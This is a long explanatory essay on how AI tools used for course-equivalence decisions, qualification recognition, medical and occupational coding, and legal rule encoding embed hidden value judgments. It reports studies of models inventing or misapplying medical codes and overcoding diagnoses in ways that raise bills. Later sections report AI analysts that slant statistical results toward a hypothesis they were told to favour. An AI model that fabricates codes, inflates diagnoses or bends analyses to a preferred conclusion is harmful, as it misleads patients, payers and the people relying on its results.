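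They also suggest that faculty could eventually check a sample of the program's matches instead of approving every pair. The cut-off would then decide all the pairs outside the sample. A university that did this could set a lower cut-off for optional courses than for those that later courses build on.

### What past decisions can teach a model

*Predicting Course Transferability Using Deep Embeddings and Traditional Classifiers* (Kim, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores between 0.971 and 0.996 (out of 1) for predicting whether two courses are equivalent. The study used 228 courses from 63 Californian campuses, all connected with five required courses for computer science students at San Francisco State University. The labels for 5,660 equivalent and 5,660 non-equivalent pairs came from existing transfer agreements.

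The test was easier than the daily work of a transfer office. The courses were of only five types, so many of the non-equivalent pairs must have combined very different subjects, such as calculus and data structures. Each course also appeared in about 99 pairs on average, and the researchers seem to have divided the pairs, rather than the courses, between training and testing. If so, almost every course in the test had also appeared in a training pair.

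Half the pairs in the study were equivalent, which also raises the share of accepted pairs that are correct. Suppose a program accepts 97% of equivalent pairs and 3% of non-equivalent ones. If half the pairs are equivalent, 97% of its acceptances are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs are equivalent, it accepts 97 of those and 297 non-equivalent pairs, so only about 25% of its acceptances are correct.

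Because the labels are past decisions, a high F1 means only that the program reproduces those decisions, including any that were too strict or too lenient. The absence of an agreement is especially weak evidence that two courses aren't equivalent, since staff may never have compared them. Kim and colleagues also assumed that equivalence works in both directions. They concede that this probably isn't true in practice, because engineering calculus may cover what a business student needs while business calculus isn't enough for an engineer.

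A better test would be whether students who received credit for a course passed the next one. This would come closer to the Lisbon question of whether a difference prevents someone from succeeding. But it would leave out students who were refused credit, since nobody knows how they would have done. A university could learn about them by admitting some borderline students who volunteer, giving them extra teaching and following their results.

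Kim and colleagues argue that finding a suitable cosine cut-off for equivalence isn't feasible, and use trained classifiers instead, but a classifier still needs a threshold. One of their most successful methods classifies a pair of qualifications using the most similar pairs in the training data. Such methods normally use the majority label. Requiring 80% of those pairs to be equivalent, rather than just over half, would prevent more wrong acceptances but cause more wrong refusals.

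### How recognition offices use AI

The Council of Europe's *Situational Analysis Report* surveyed 138 institutions that evaluate qualifications, mostly universities and national recognition centres. For this work, 101 didn't use AI, 20 were experimenting with it and 17 used it regularly. Translation was the most common use among the other 37, with 25 mentions, and 16 institutions used AI to help evaluate credentials, for example by suggesting equivalents. Thirty-four of the 37 said AI supported the decision without replacing experts' judgement.

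A suggestion can still influence an officer who is short of time. The survey didn't measure how often officers overruled suggestions, and few institutions had safeguards that would help reveal this. Only five of the 37 users confirmed carrying out a risk assessment. Nine tell applicants that AI is involved, and six have systems that can explain their recommendations. An applicant who doesn't know that a program suggested a poor match will find it harder to challenge on appeal. Italy and Romania supplied almost half the responses, so the figures may not represent Europe as a whole.

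American universities seem to be at a similar stage. *AI-Supported Credit Mobility* (Kilgore and Boeding, 2025) reports a survey in which 94% of respondents saw potential for AI in evaluating credits, but only 15% said their institution used it. Only 6% of those invited took part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

Recognition bodies are preparing for wider use of AI. Universities in several countries are already testing tools to support automatic recognition, according to Finocchietti's *Breakout sessions on recognition and artificial intelligence* (2026). HK-dir's *QualifAI* describes a project by the Norwegian, Dutch and French recognition bodies to test software and publish guidelines. The Council of Europe announced in *Situational Analysis Report Highlights Human-Centred AI in Qualification Recognition* (2026) that guidelines and training are in preparation,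 and it has also reported plans for a new text on AI-enabled recognition to accompany the Lisbon Convention.

The Council of Europe's survey report recommends measuring wrong acceptances and wrong refusals, as well as how often appeals succeed. An office that relied on appeals alone could find and correct its wrong refusals but miss its wrong acceptances, because applicants rarely complain about being accepted.

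### Whether models favour famous universities

Under the Lisbon Convention, countries must assess qualifications solely on the knowledge and skills achieved. Nuffic accepts differences in quality that national authorities recognise, but it says recognition shouldn't depend on an institution's place in international rankings. A language model's training data may contain far more praise of famous universities than of obscure ones, so the model could assign a higher probability of equivalence to graduates of famous universities for the same education.

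Experiments on related tasks give some support to this worry. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models score candidates. One experiment varied the prestige of a candidate's institution separately from its country. Another varied the prestige of the institution and of the journal that published the candidate's work, and the journal's prestige affected scores more. The paper also cites earlier evidence of prestige bias in peer review and university recommendations. But scoring candidates is different from deciding whether a diploma meets a fixed requirement, so these results are a reason to test recognition tools for bias but don't prove that they are biased.

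The SUNY study didn't test for prejudice against less prestigious colleges, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Kwak and colleagues use "institutional biases" to mean quirks in how colleges describe their courses, and they didn't design their method to remove prejudice. The method learns from past agreements, so it could have learned any prejudice they contained. The program found 24 times as many new pairs as existing ones for transfers between four-year institutions, but only 5.5 times as many for transfers from two-year to four-year institutions. Prejudice could explain the difference, but staff may already have covered more of the common two-year to four-year route, or the colleges may offer different courses.

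Bias against particular countries could matter more in international recognition. Institutions in the Council of Europe's survey used AI mainly for qualifications from outside Europe, where language barriers and limited access to official sources make documents harder to review. Officers are therefore most likely to use a model when they would have the most trouble noticing its mistakes.

An office could test a model for bias by giving it the same syllabus, credits and proof of accreditation several times, changing only the names of the university and country. The documents need to be complete, because if the syllabus is missing, the university's name may be legitimate evidence of what the applicant studied. If changing the names lowers the model's probability that the qualifications are equivalent from 0.55 to 0.45, the applicant loses recognition under a threshold of 0.5 but not under a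 threshold of 0.2. The office should therefore run the test on cases close to its own threshold, where a small bias can change the decision.

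## What coding errors reveal

Coding errors can expose choices that nobody thought to look for, because a model that codes thousands of patients or workers often makes consistent errors. A test such as swapping the names on a diploma requires someone to suspect a particular bias first. Many wrong codes are plain mistakes, however, and anyone looking for value judgments has to set those aside first.

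### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | A number that no edition of SNOMED CT contains | Software that looks the code up |
| Code from the wrong version or country | A British code in an American patient's record | Software that checks the edition and its date |
| Real code that breaks a coding rule | "Difficulty walking", added for a patient whose displaced disc explains it | Somebody who reads the record and knows the rules |
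| Code that another convention would accept | A Zambian chicken seller coded as a market trader instead of a street vendor | Somebody who knows which convention the users want |

An invented code can't reflect a value judgment, because it matches no category and so doesn't favour one answer over another. It can still hurt a patient whose insurer rejects the claim.

A code from the wrong edition is also a plain mistake if the user has named the edition, since a fully informed coder would use that one. But every edition contains its owners' decisions about which conditions to separate, merge or leave out. A model that puts a British code in an American record applies British decisions to an American patient without telling anyone. The people who wrote the British edition made any value judgments in the code, and the model has only put them in the wrong place. If the user never named an edition,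 the model has made a hidden choice of jurisdiction.

Coding rules often settle a trade-off in advance. American outpatient rules allow a diagnosis to be coded only once it is confirmed, which keeps false diagnoses off patients' records but also hides how many patients had a suspected condition. A single violation may be a mistake, but a model that repeatedly codes suspected diagnoses as confirmed replaces the rule-makers' trade-off with one that disadvantages different patients.

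A code marked as an error may be correct under another coding convention. In the Brazilian test of 33 models, a search for *uso de droga* (drug use) returned codes for both recreational use and substance abuse disorder, but the answer key accepted only one. De Almeida and colleagues noticed this when they read a model's reasoning, which treated both codes as plausible, and concluded that the key was at fault. The choice matters to the patient because a recorded disorder may help them get treatment, but their next doctor or insurer may also see it.

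### Invented codes and foreign editions

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent SNOMED CT codes. They used 272 hospital discharge summaries, keeping 68 for the test, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 code the medical phrases in them. They counted a code as invented if it wasn't in the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

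| Set-up | Invented, share of all codes given | Invented, share of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the phrases and gives their exact positions | 12–19% | 19–55% |
| Model finds the phrases and quotes them | 11–18% | 25–35% |
| Researchers mark the phrases to code | 14–19% | 34–53% |
| Model finds the phrases, then chooses from five search results for each | Under 0.01% | 0.02% or less |

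The two columns differ because the models reused correct codes but rarely repeated an invented one. If a model gives the right code for high blood pressure 80 times and invents 20 different codes once each, the invented codes are 20% of its answers but 20 of its 21 distinct codes.

The models invented a larger share of their codes when the researchers marked the phrases than when the models quoted phrases they chose themselves. This may be because the prompts required a code for every marked phrase, with no option to decline, whereas models choosing their own phrases could skip any they couldn't code.

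Most invented codes are easy to catch. Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which a formula calculates from the other digits, like the last digit of a bank card number. In one set-up, 55% of Claude Sonnet's distinct codes were invented, and 54% broke the format rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A hospital could automatically reject codes that break the rules, without using any medical knowledge.

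The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. For these, GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. It once gave the correct LOINC code for MCV, and another time gave the code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Born and colleagues count both as invented, though both exist and the first has the right meaning.

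Codes from other editions are harder to spot because they pass the format check. National health services and companies add their own codes to SNOMED CT in sets called extensions. Without retrieval, each model mixed codes from two to ten extensions. Claude Opus used only two when the researchers marked the phrases, but one was from Britain's National Health Service and the other from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Neither designed its codes for the hospital whose notes the model was reading. A hospital that counted patients by code could find the same condition split between two countries' categories.

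The models also used codes that SNOMED CT had retired. These made up 3.6 to 4.7% of the distinct codes they used without retrieval and less than 1% with it. Born and colleagues point out that codes often appear in training text without a version. A retired code can be a harmless duplicate, but it can also preserve a view that the classification's owners have abandoned, as the old codes for gender incongruence do.

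Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but the models still chose poorly. For each medical concept, Born and colleagues took all the text that either the model or the answer key had labeled with the concept's code, and measured the share that both had labeled with it. This score averaged 12–15% for the models with retrieval and 50% for KIRI, a dictionary lookup program. When the researchers gave partial credit for codes with similar meanings, the models' scores rose to 41–45% and KIRI's to 64%. Many of the codes counted as wrong must therefore have been near misses, such as a slightly broader term, and some users would have accepted them.

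The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to rebuild most of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. It also makes the accuracy scores less reliable, since a model loses points wherever its coding conventions differ from Emtelligent's. The counts of invented and retired codes are unaffected because they depend only on the official list. All three models now have successors, which may invent fewer codes, but a hospital can run the same check on any model.

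### Adding diagnoses the rules leave out

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) looked at errors that no format check would find. They had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes and compared the experts' codes with those of Claude, Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024. With a one-line prompt, the best model reached an F1 of 43 out of 100.

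The models often coded a symptom when the note already gave its cause. One patient had a displaced disc that fully explained their difficulty walking, and a model coded both. The models also coded conditions that doctors only suspected, which outpatient coding rules prohibit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models tend to overcode, meaning that they add plausible codes that don't belong. Their account is qualitative, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is.

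These errors affect people differently. An extra symptom code mostly clutters the record and inflates counts of that symptom. Coding a suspected condition as confirmed records a disease the patient may not have. In one note, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a test used to diagnose diabetes, and assigned a diabetes code. This was a misreading, not a value judgment, but it harms the patient in the same way.

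Yuan and colleagues consider overcoding preferable to undercoding, because human coders can delete an extra code more easily than they can notice a missing one. This is a judgment about which error is worse, like the ones behind the thresholds for diplomas, and it makes sense if a person checks every note. If a hospital sends the codes straight to an insurer, nobody deletes the extras. A developer who tuned a model for a hospital that checks its codes, then sold it to one that doesn't, would pass on a preference that doesn't suit the second hospital.

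### Whether AI tools raise the bill

American hospitals and doctors are usually paid more for more complex patients, so overcoding can be profitable. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, the scribes' fuller notes can justify billing a visit at a higher level, and the software often suggests codes that doctors might have left out. Doctors may also see more patients in the time they save, which raises their income without making any patient look sicker.

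Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared doctors who used a scribe with colleagues who didn't. Digital Health Insights reports that the study covered 1.2 million visits and 1,565 doctors. Scribe users billed 1.81 more "relative value units" a week, the unit in which the public insurer Medicare prices doctors' work, or about $3,044 more a year per doctor. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, a rise of 2.8%, which implies a baseline of about 29 visits a week. Each visit was worth 0.04 more units, which adds up to about 1.2 units over 29 visits, so higher-value visits could explain a good part of the gain.

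Insurers denied the scribe users' claims no more often than other doctors' claims. This suggests that the notes supported the codes, but insurers didn't see the visits and can't tell whether a note overstates what happened. UCSF cautions that the doctors had volunteered to use the scribes and all worked for one health system, and that the study doesn't show whether they did more for their patients or just coded differently.

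Trilliant Health, a market research company, also found that outpatient billing moved to higher levels after six large health systems adopted AI scribes, according to ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times the UCSF figure.

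Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports the largest estimate, which comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. The association estimates that a rise in complex diagnoses cost its members $942 million from 2023 to 2025. About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for treatment, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery. The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

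Insurers that blame hospitals and hospitals that deny responsibility both have an interest in doing so. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes, including an ageing population. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that the companies that make the tools blame the billing system.

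The insurers' finding about care is their best evidence, since sicker patients usually need more treatment. But mild anaemia may need none, and whether it belongs on the bill depends partly on convention. Coders use a principle called MEAT, under which a condition counts if the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated it. The insurer's bill would be the same either way, but the code fails that test if software found the anaemia in a single laboratory value that no doctor looked at, and arguably passes if a doctor saw the value and decided to do nothing.

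A Trilliant researcher offers another reading in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. She argues that doctors probably used to undercode because their notes were incomplete or they feared breaking the False Claims Act, a law against overcharging the government. A doctor who fears prosecution has good reason to choose the lower code in doubtful cases. An AI scribe would not lower codes for that reason, so it could raise bills by following the rules.

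These tools probably raise billed severity. It is still unclear whether the new bills are too high or the old ones were too low, because these analyses count bills, and finding out would require rereading patients' records. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also considers the tools' accuracy hard to verify and their overall effect on spending uncertain.

### Who set the right answers in Zambia

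An error rate also depends on who decided what counts as correct. Interviewers for Zambia's statistics agency ask people about their work, then assign each person a code from the international occupation list and one from the international industry list. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence*, gave seven models 1,000 of the written answers, each with the 20 or so codes most similar to it.

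The models chose the right occupation in 60 to 63% of cases, compared with about 51% for the enumerators, and the right industry in 57 to 66%, compared with about 48%. The cheapest model, GPT-5 Nano, coded all 1,000 answers for $1.07.

The codes treated as correct came from officials at the agency who oversee the survey. These experts coded the answers independently of the enumerators, but the test may still have favoured the models. The enumerators had heard people describe their jobs, while the models saw only a few written words. If the officials also worked from the written answers, an enumerator who heard that a man managed a shop but wrote down only "selling goods" could have coded his job correctly and still been marked wrong.

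The researchers also showed the models 11 worked examples, with explanations of why each code was correct. Some explain facts about Zambia. Without them, models tended to treat "selling chicken" as work in a fast-food chain, an assumption that fits a rich country better. So a model can apply another country's assumptions even when it uses the correct list.

Other explanations are conventions. The researchers code the chicken seller as a street food vendor, although they admit that the code for market traders is also plausible. They tell the models to treat every soldier as a commissioned officer unless the answer indicates otherwise, although most soldiers in any army are unlikely to be officers. A model that follows this instruction may score well while getting the soldier's rank wrong.

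Rossow and colleagues doubt parts of the key. In some cases, their own knowledge of Zambia supported the model's code over the officials'. They also found that officials, enumerators and models all coded vague answers inconsistently. "Retail sale of meat products", for example, could mean a butcher's or a general food shop, which have different industry codes.

The models' advantage is still useful to an agency that wants its conventions applied consistently, but it doesn't show that the models identify Zambians' occupations more accurately than the interviewers did.

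The choice of coder changes the estimated mix of occupations in Zambia. When the researchers recoded 7,701 workers from the 2022 survey with GPT-5 mini, the share of managers fell from 8.9% to 1.8%, and the share of service and sales workers rose from 27.7% to 32.8%. They suggest that Zambia may be turning into a service economy faster than people had thought, but part of the difference could come from how each coder treats people who run a small business alone. Nobody had checked the 2022 codes against an official key. GPT-5 mini also put almost nobody in the armed forces, while the enumerators put 1.6% of workers there. This looks like a software fault, because armed forces codes begin with a zero, which spreadsheets often drop.

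### An answer key made with a crosswalk

The answer key is more complicated in the occupational study by Langezaal and colleagues, where a program matched the human coders' detailed code for 42.6% of jobs. The job descriptions came from a study of lymphoma among Chinese populations in East Asia. Coders first gave each job a code from Taiwan's occupation list, working in Chinese. The study team then translated the descriptions into English and used a crosswalk to convert the codes to ISCO-88, an earlier edition of the international list. A third coder settled disagreements and cases where one Taiwanese code had several international counterparts.

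The program received only the English text and the international list. When its code differed from the key, the program may have misclassified the job, or the translation or the crosswalk may have changed the answer. Langezaal and colleagues acknowledge that both steps could have lowered the program's score. A crosswalk can thus set the standard by which people judge a model that codes directly.

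Some disagreements follow a pattern. ISCO-88 separates the directors of larger companies from the managers of small ones, but the descriptions rarely mention a company's size. The program agreed with the key on only 2.3% of the directors and usually coded them as managers of small businesses, who are more common. The human coders may have looked up the companies or followed a rule that a "boss" is a director. When the company's size is unknown, neither default is a factual error, but the two would produce very different counts of people in senior jobs.

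The program also often chose a more specific code than the key did. The key placed many farmers in the general group "market gardeners and crop growers", but the program assigned the same code in only 3.9% of those cases. It put almost half of them in the more specific group "field crop and vegetable growers". Langezaal and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give a detailed code even when the description doesn't support one. The program uses a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so larger models may behave differently.

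### A check for direction

A simple calculation shows whether errors lean one way. Count the cases where the model's code is more severe than the key's, or where it adds a diagnosis (overcoded), and those where its code is milder or it omits one (undercoded). Then:

direction = (overcoded − undercoded) / (overcoded + undercoded)

The result runs from −1, when every error is an undercoding, to 1, when every error is an overcoding. With 70 overcoded and 30 undercoded cases, it is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4.

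The same formula works for any pair of opposite errors. In the Zambian recoding, the enumerators coded 595 people as managers when GPT-5 mini didn't, and GPT-5 mini coded 51 people as managers when the enumerators didn't. The enumerators' lean towards "manager", relative to the model, is (595 − 51) / 646 = 0.84. In the lymphoma data, the program's most common errors for bookkeepers were coding them as accounting clerks, a less skilled occupation (55.5% of bookkeepers), and as accountants or finance managers, which rank higher (27.5% together). The program's lean towards the higher-ranked occupations is (27.5 − 55.5) / 83 = −0.34. If a visa depended on skill level, these errors would hurt bookkeepers more often than they helped them.

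The number of errors matters as well as the ratio. Seven overcoded cases and three undercoded ones give the same 0.4 as 70 and 30. But if both errors were equally likely, a split at least this skewed towards overcoding would happen by chance about 17% of the time with 10 errors, and about once in 25,000 times with 100. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so 70 unnecessary symptom codes would outweigh 30 missed cancers.

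If errors lean one way more than chance would explain, they have a common cause, and the lean shows which group bears most of them. That is enough reason to investigate, especially if the same group always loses. But the lean depends on the answer key used to identify errors. Suppose the Trilliant researcher is right about undercoding, and a review finds that 40 of the 70 patients counted as overcoded did have the condition, which earlier coders had missed. Those 40 codes were correct, which leaves 30 overcoded and 30 undercoded cases, so the errors no longer lean either way.

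A coder who thinks both errors are equally bad can still lean toward one of them, depending on the evidence, so a lean does not prove that a model, or its developer, considers one error worse than the other. Suppose 100 notes contain equally strong evidence of a condition, and 30 of the patients have it. The coder should leave the condition out every time, because each patient is more likely not to have it. That undercodes 30 patients and overcodes none, for a direction of −1. If 70 of the patients had the condition, the same coder should include it every time, which overcodes 30 patients and undercodes none, for a direction of 1.

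A score of 0 doesn't prove neutrality either. If missing a condition is much worse than adding one wrongly, as it might be on a list of patients to call back for tests, a good coder should overcode.

To work out a model's trade-off, an organisation also needs to know how likely the condition was in the cases the model coded. If the model regularly adds a diagnosis when the evidence makes it only 30% likely to be correct, it is coding as if a missed condition were at least 2.3 times as bad as a false diagnosis (0.7 / 0.3), whether or not anybody chose that ratio.

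## Finding the choices by comparing alternative crosswalks

Measuring errors requires an answer key, which contains choices of its own. A mapper can look for hidden choices without an answer key by building the crosswalk several times and changing one choice each time. If a worker qualifies for a visa under one defensible version but not another, the visa depends on the choice that differs between them, even if nobody knew they were making it. If nobody's result changes, that choice doesn't matter for this use of the crosswalk, though it may matter for another.

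### Changing one choice at a time

The mapper starts with a baseline crosswalk and a result that matters to someone, such as who gets a place on a retraining programme. The mapper then changes one thing, runs the mapping again and lists every case with a different result. Counting changed codes is a poor substitute for comparing results, because two different codes can lead to the same decision.

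| What to change | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ask for a match for counting nurses, then for licensing them |
| Criterion | Match on tasks, then on education |
| Direction | Map the target list to the source list instead |
| Hub | Go through the international occupation list, then through the American one |
| Model | Give the same prompt to another company's model |

With two options for each of these five choices, changing one choice at a time takes six runs, including the baseline, while trying every combination takes 32. The shorter method shows which choice caused each flip but misses choices that matter only in combination. Suppose a worker has two linked codes, both on a list of shortage occupations, and needs only one to qualify. Removing either link alone changes nothing, but removing both disqualifies the worker.

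*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) shows how much the definition of exposure to AI can affect which workers count as exposed. It sorts American workers into five wage groups of about 26 million each and compares five measures of their occupations' exposure. Average exposure in the best-paid group is 2.8 times that in the worst-paid group under one measure and 4.9 times under another. Switching from the first of these measures to the second also cuts the share of the worst-paid group in occupations that score above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5%, and raises the share of the best-paid group from 34.2% to 38.4%. If a retraining programme used 0.5 as its cut-off, the switch would remove about 1.1 million workers in the worst-paid group and add about 1.1 million in the best-paid group.

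*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* tested alternative crosswalks and found that none reversed a sector's result.

Some researchers already leave out the cases whose label would change with the choice of match. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) studies laws that restrict when private employers may ask job applicants about criminal records. It labels occupations in an American census survey as high or low, depending on how much preparation the job requires. Some survey codes correspond to several detailed occupations, of which some are high and others low. The paper leaves those codes unlabelled, along with two that have no counterpart, so 431 of the 481 codes have a label. The other 48 are roughly a list of occupations whose label depends on which match the analyst picks. Leaving out the unlabelled codes avoids an arbitrary choice, but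 it removes 11% of the workers from that part of the analysis, and they may differ from those who remain.

### Mapping there and back

In a round-trip test, the mapper translates a code into the target system and then translates the result back with a separately built table. If this produces only the original code, little was probably lost in translation. If it produces other codes, with or without the original, something changed in at least one of the two translations.

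The mapper should test a crosswalk in both directions. The old American diagnosis code for microscopic hematuria, for example, corresponds to three new ones. If all three map back to it, converting the old code to the new ones and back appears to lose nothing. But converting the new code for the benign form to the old code and back gives all three new codes, so the record no longer shows that the condition was benign. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* describes a system that sorts the old American codes by how they map. Its most difficult group, "convoluted", consists of codes with complex links in both directions.

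Comparing mappings in both directions can also reveal links that one direction misses. Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping*, find the closest target for every source code and the closest source for every target code, and treat a link found in either direction as a candidate. This can add target codes that weren't the closest match for any source code. A language model then selects every candidate that describes "the same or highly similar clinical condition". The prompt doesn't define "highly similar" and tells the model not to explain its selections, so a mapper could test that choice by changing the phrase to "a condition with the same treatment" and seeing which links disappear.

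A round trip can't catch a mistake that appears in both tables. If a model confuses nurses with midwives in both directions, "nurse" maps to "midwife" on the way out and back to "nurse" on the return. The test is weaker still if the mapper reads one table backwards, because a wrong link then leads back to where it started. *The Delegation Divide* uses an official table of American occupation codes in reverse, which may be adequate for its purpose but provides no independent check.

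Hubs cause another problem. *OxO2* (2025) describes an earlier version of a mapping browser that followed chains of up to three links. If the first link leads up to a broader category and the second leads down to a narrower one, the chain doesn't determine how the two ends are related. For example, "nurse" leads up to "health worker", which can lead down to either "registered nurse" or "dentist".

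Crosswalks that contain no contradictions separately can produce them when merged. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, linked a British standard for exchanging government information to three vocabularies for describing buildings. A reasoning program checked each of the three crosswalks separately and found no contradictions. When Rovai merged them, nothing could belong to five of the categories in one vocabulary, Brick. "Floor" has different meanings in the British standard and Brick, but the contradiction appeared only when the program also applied a third vocabulary's rules about which kinds of thing can't overlap. Deleting the "floor" link fixed the problem. The merged crosswalks then implied 290 links between vocabularies, which nobody had written.

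The "floor" link was a mistake, and any mapper would want to remove it. A logic check of this kind can't find a link that is consistent but favours one group of people over another. The mapper has to look at what happens to individual cases to find one.

### Two rules for one licence

Suppose a regulation lists two conditions for recognising a foreign nurse, a foreign licence and two years' practice, without making clear whether the nurse needs both. One model turns it into rule A, which requires both, and another into rule B, which requires either.

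| Foreign licence | Two years' practice | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Accept |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Accept |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

The rules give different results exactly when only one of the two conditions holds. That leaves two cases for a person to decide: a newly licensed nurse with little experience, and a nurse who has worked for ten years in a country that doesn't license nurses.

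Someone who would refuse both nurses wants rule A, and someone who would accept both wants rule B. Asking about cases can also reveal a rule that neither model proposed. For example, someone who would accept the licensed nurse but refuse the experienced one wants a rule based only on the licence.

The number of disputed cases doesn't show how many people those cases affect. If 600 of 1,000 applicants meet both conditions, 300 have only the licence, 60 have only the practice and 40 have neither, the two rules give different results for 360 people.

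### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair did this with real laws, including parts of the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act. Their method has four steps.

1. Nine language models each turned ten legal provisions into decision trees. The top of a tree is a legal result, such as "this AI practice is prohibited", and the branches are conditions joined by "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not". This produced 90 trees, which form 360 pairs about the same provision.
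2. Claude Opus 4.6 linked the parts of different trees that express the same legal concept.
3. For each pair, a solver, which is a program that searches for combinations of true and false conditions, found all the cases on which the two trees disagree. It reduced each one to a small set of facts that is enough to force the disagreement.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up selected disagreements as short scenarios that a lawyer could judge.

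The second step is also a kind of crosswalk, and Vernie and Grabmair couldn't measure its accuracy because no answer key exists. Two lawyers asked to write one would probably disagree for the same reasons as the models. Vernie and Grabmair chose Claude Opus because it was the only one of three candidates that gave consistent links on every provision they tested, though they acknowledge that a model can be consistently wrong.

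In 304 of the 360 pairs, the trees had enough linked parts for a useful comparison. About half of these pairs were equivalent, meaning the two trees gave the same answer in every case the solver could compare. Pairs that disagreed did so on between 1 and 58,283 patterns of facts.

The share of two trees that matched was almost unrelated to how often they gave different results, with a rank correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Replacing a single "or" with "and" can change the results for thousands of cases while leaving the rest of the tree the same. Crosswalks may behave similarly, since two tables that match on 99% of their rows can still classify many people differently if the other 1% includes a common occupation.

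One of Vernie and Grabmair's scenarios concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. The article exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and doesn't use it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four models' trees prohibit the system, four allow it, and the ninth lacks the relevant branch.

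In the four trees that allow the system, law enforcement is a separate exception, while the others also require that the data was lawfully acquired. Lawyers disagree about the wording too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, law enforcement is one example of a single exception, while the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading. A court could settle the question, but until one does, an agency that uses one of these models to encode the article is also choosing a reading, and that choice affects the people whose faces the police scan.

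Another disagreement was a mistake. In a scenario about a gym contract, Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not individually negotiated, although the law treats one of them only as a rule about who must prove what. So someone still has to sort a list of flips into mistakes, conventions and value judgments.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

People who analyse the same data can reach different conclusions. In one experiment, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, one claim from each of 100 studies was reanalysed by at least five people, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a set tolerance.

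AI makes it practical to repeat such experiments thousands of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave four models the red-card data and two other datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precise quantity to estimate. They varied the instructions from sceptical about the hypothesis to determined to support it. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited the runs under separate instructions and passed 3,303 of the 4,946.

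Analysts given the most determined instructions supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with those instructions and 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Merely telling a model that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief could have a larger effect. They told some AI analysts that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others that immigration strengthens it, and asked both groups for a rigorous analysis. The two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. A smaller gap remained after Miao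 and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

The difference between the two studies may come from how much the analysts searched. Miao and colleagues had each analyst try 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then report one. The groups hardly differed in the first round, but the gap grew as they saw more results and grew again when they chose which model to report.

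The problem showed only when someone compared the analyses, because most were reasonable on their own. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 78% of these, a majority of the experts found no major error.

Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable way of analysing the data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The same idea could apply to crosswalks. Suppose an agency's crosswalk makes 5,000 people ineligible for a benefit. If only six of 200 defensible alternatives exclude at least that many, the m-value is 0.03, and the people excluded could reasonably ask why the agency chose its crosswalk.

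### How few choices drove the spread

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for an American stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. They looked for the single choice that best explained the differences between the agents' answers.

| Feature | Most important choice | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
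| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | Use logarithms or not | 88% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Volatility | Use logarithms or not | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Ignore plus and minus signs or keep them | 17% |
| Dealers' earnings per trade | How to weight trades | 14% |

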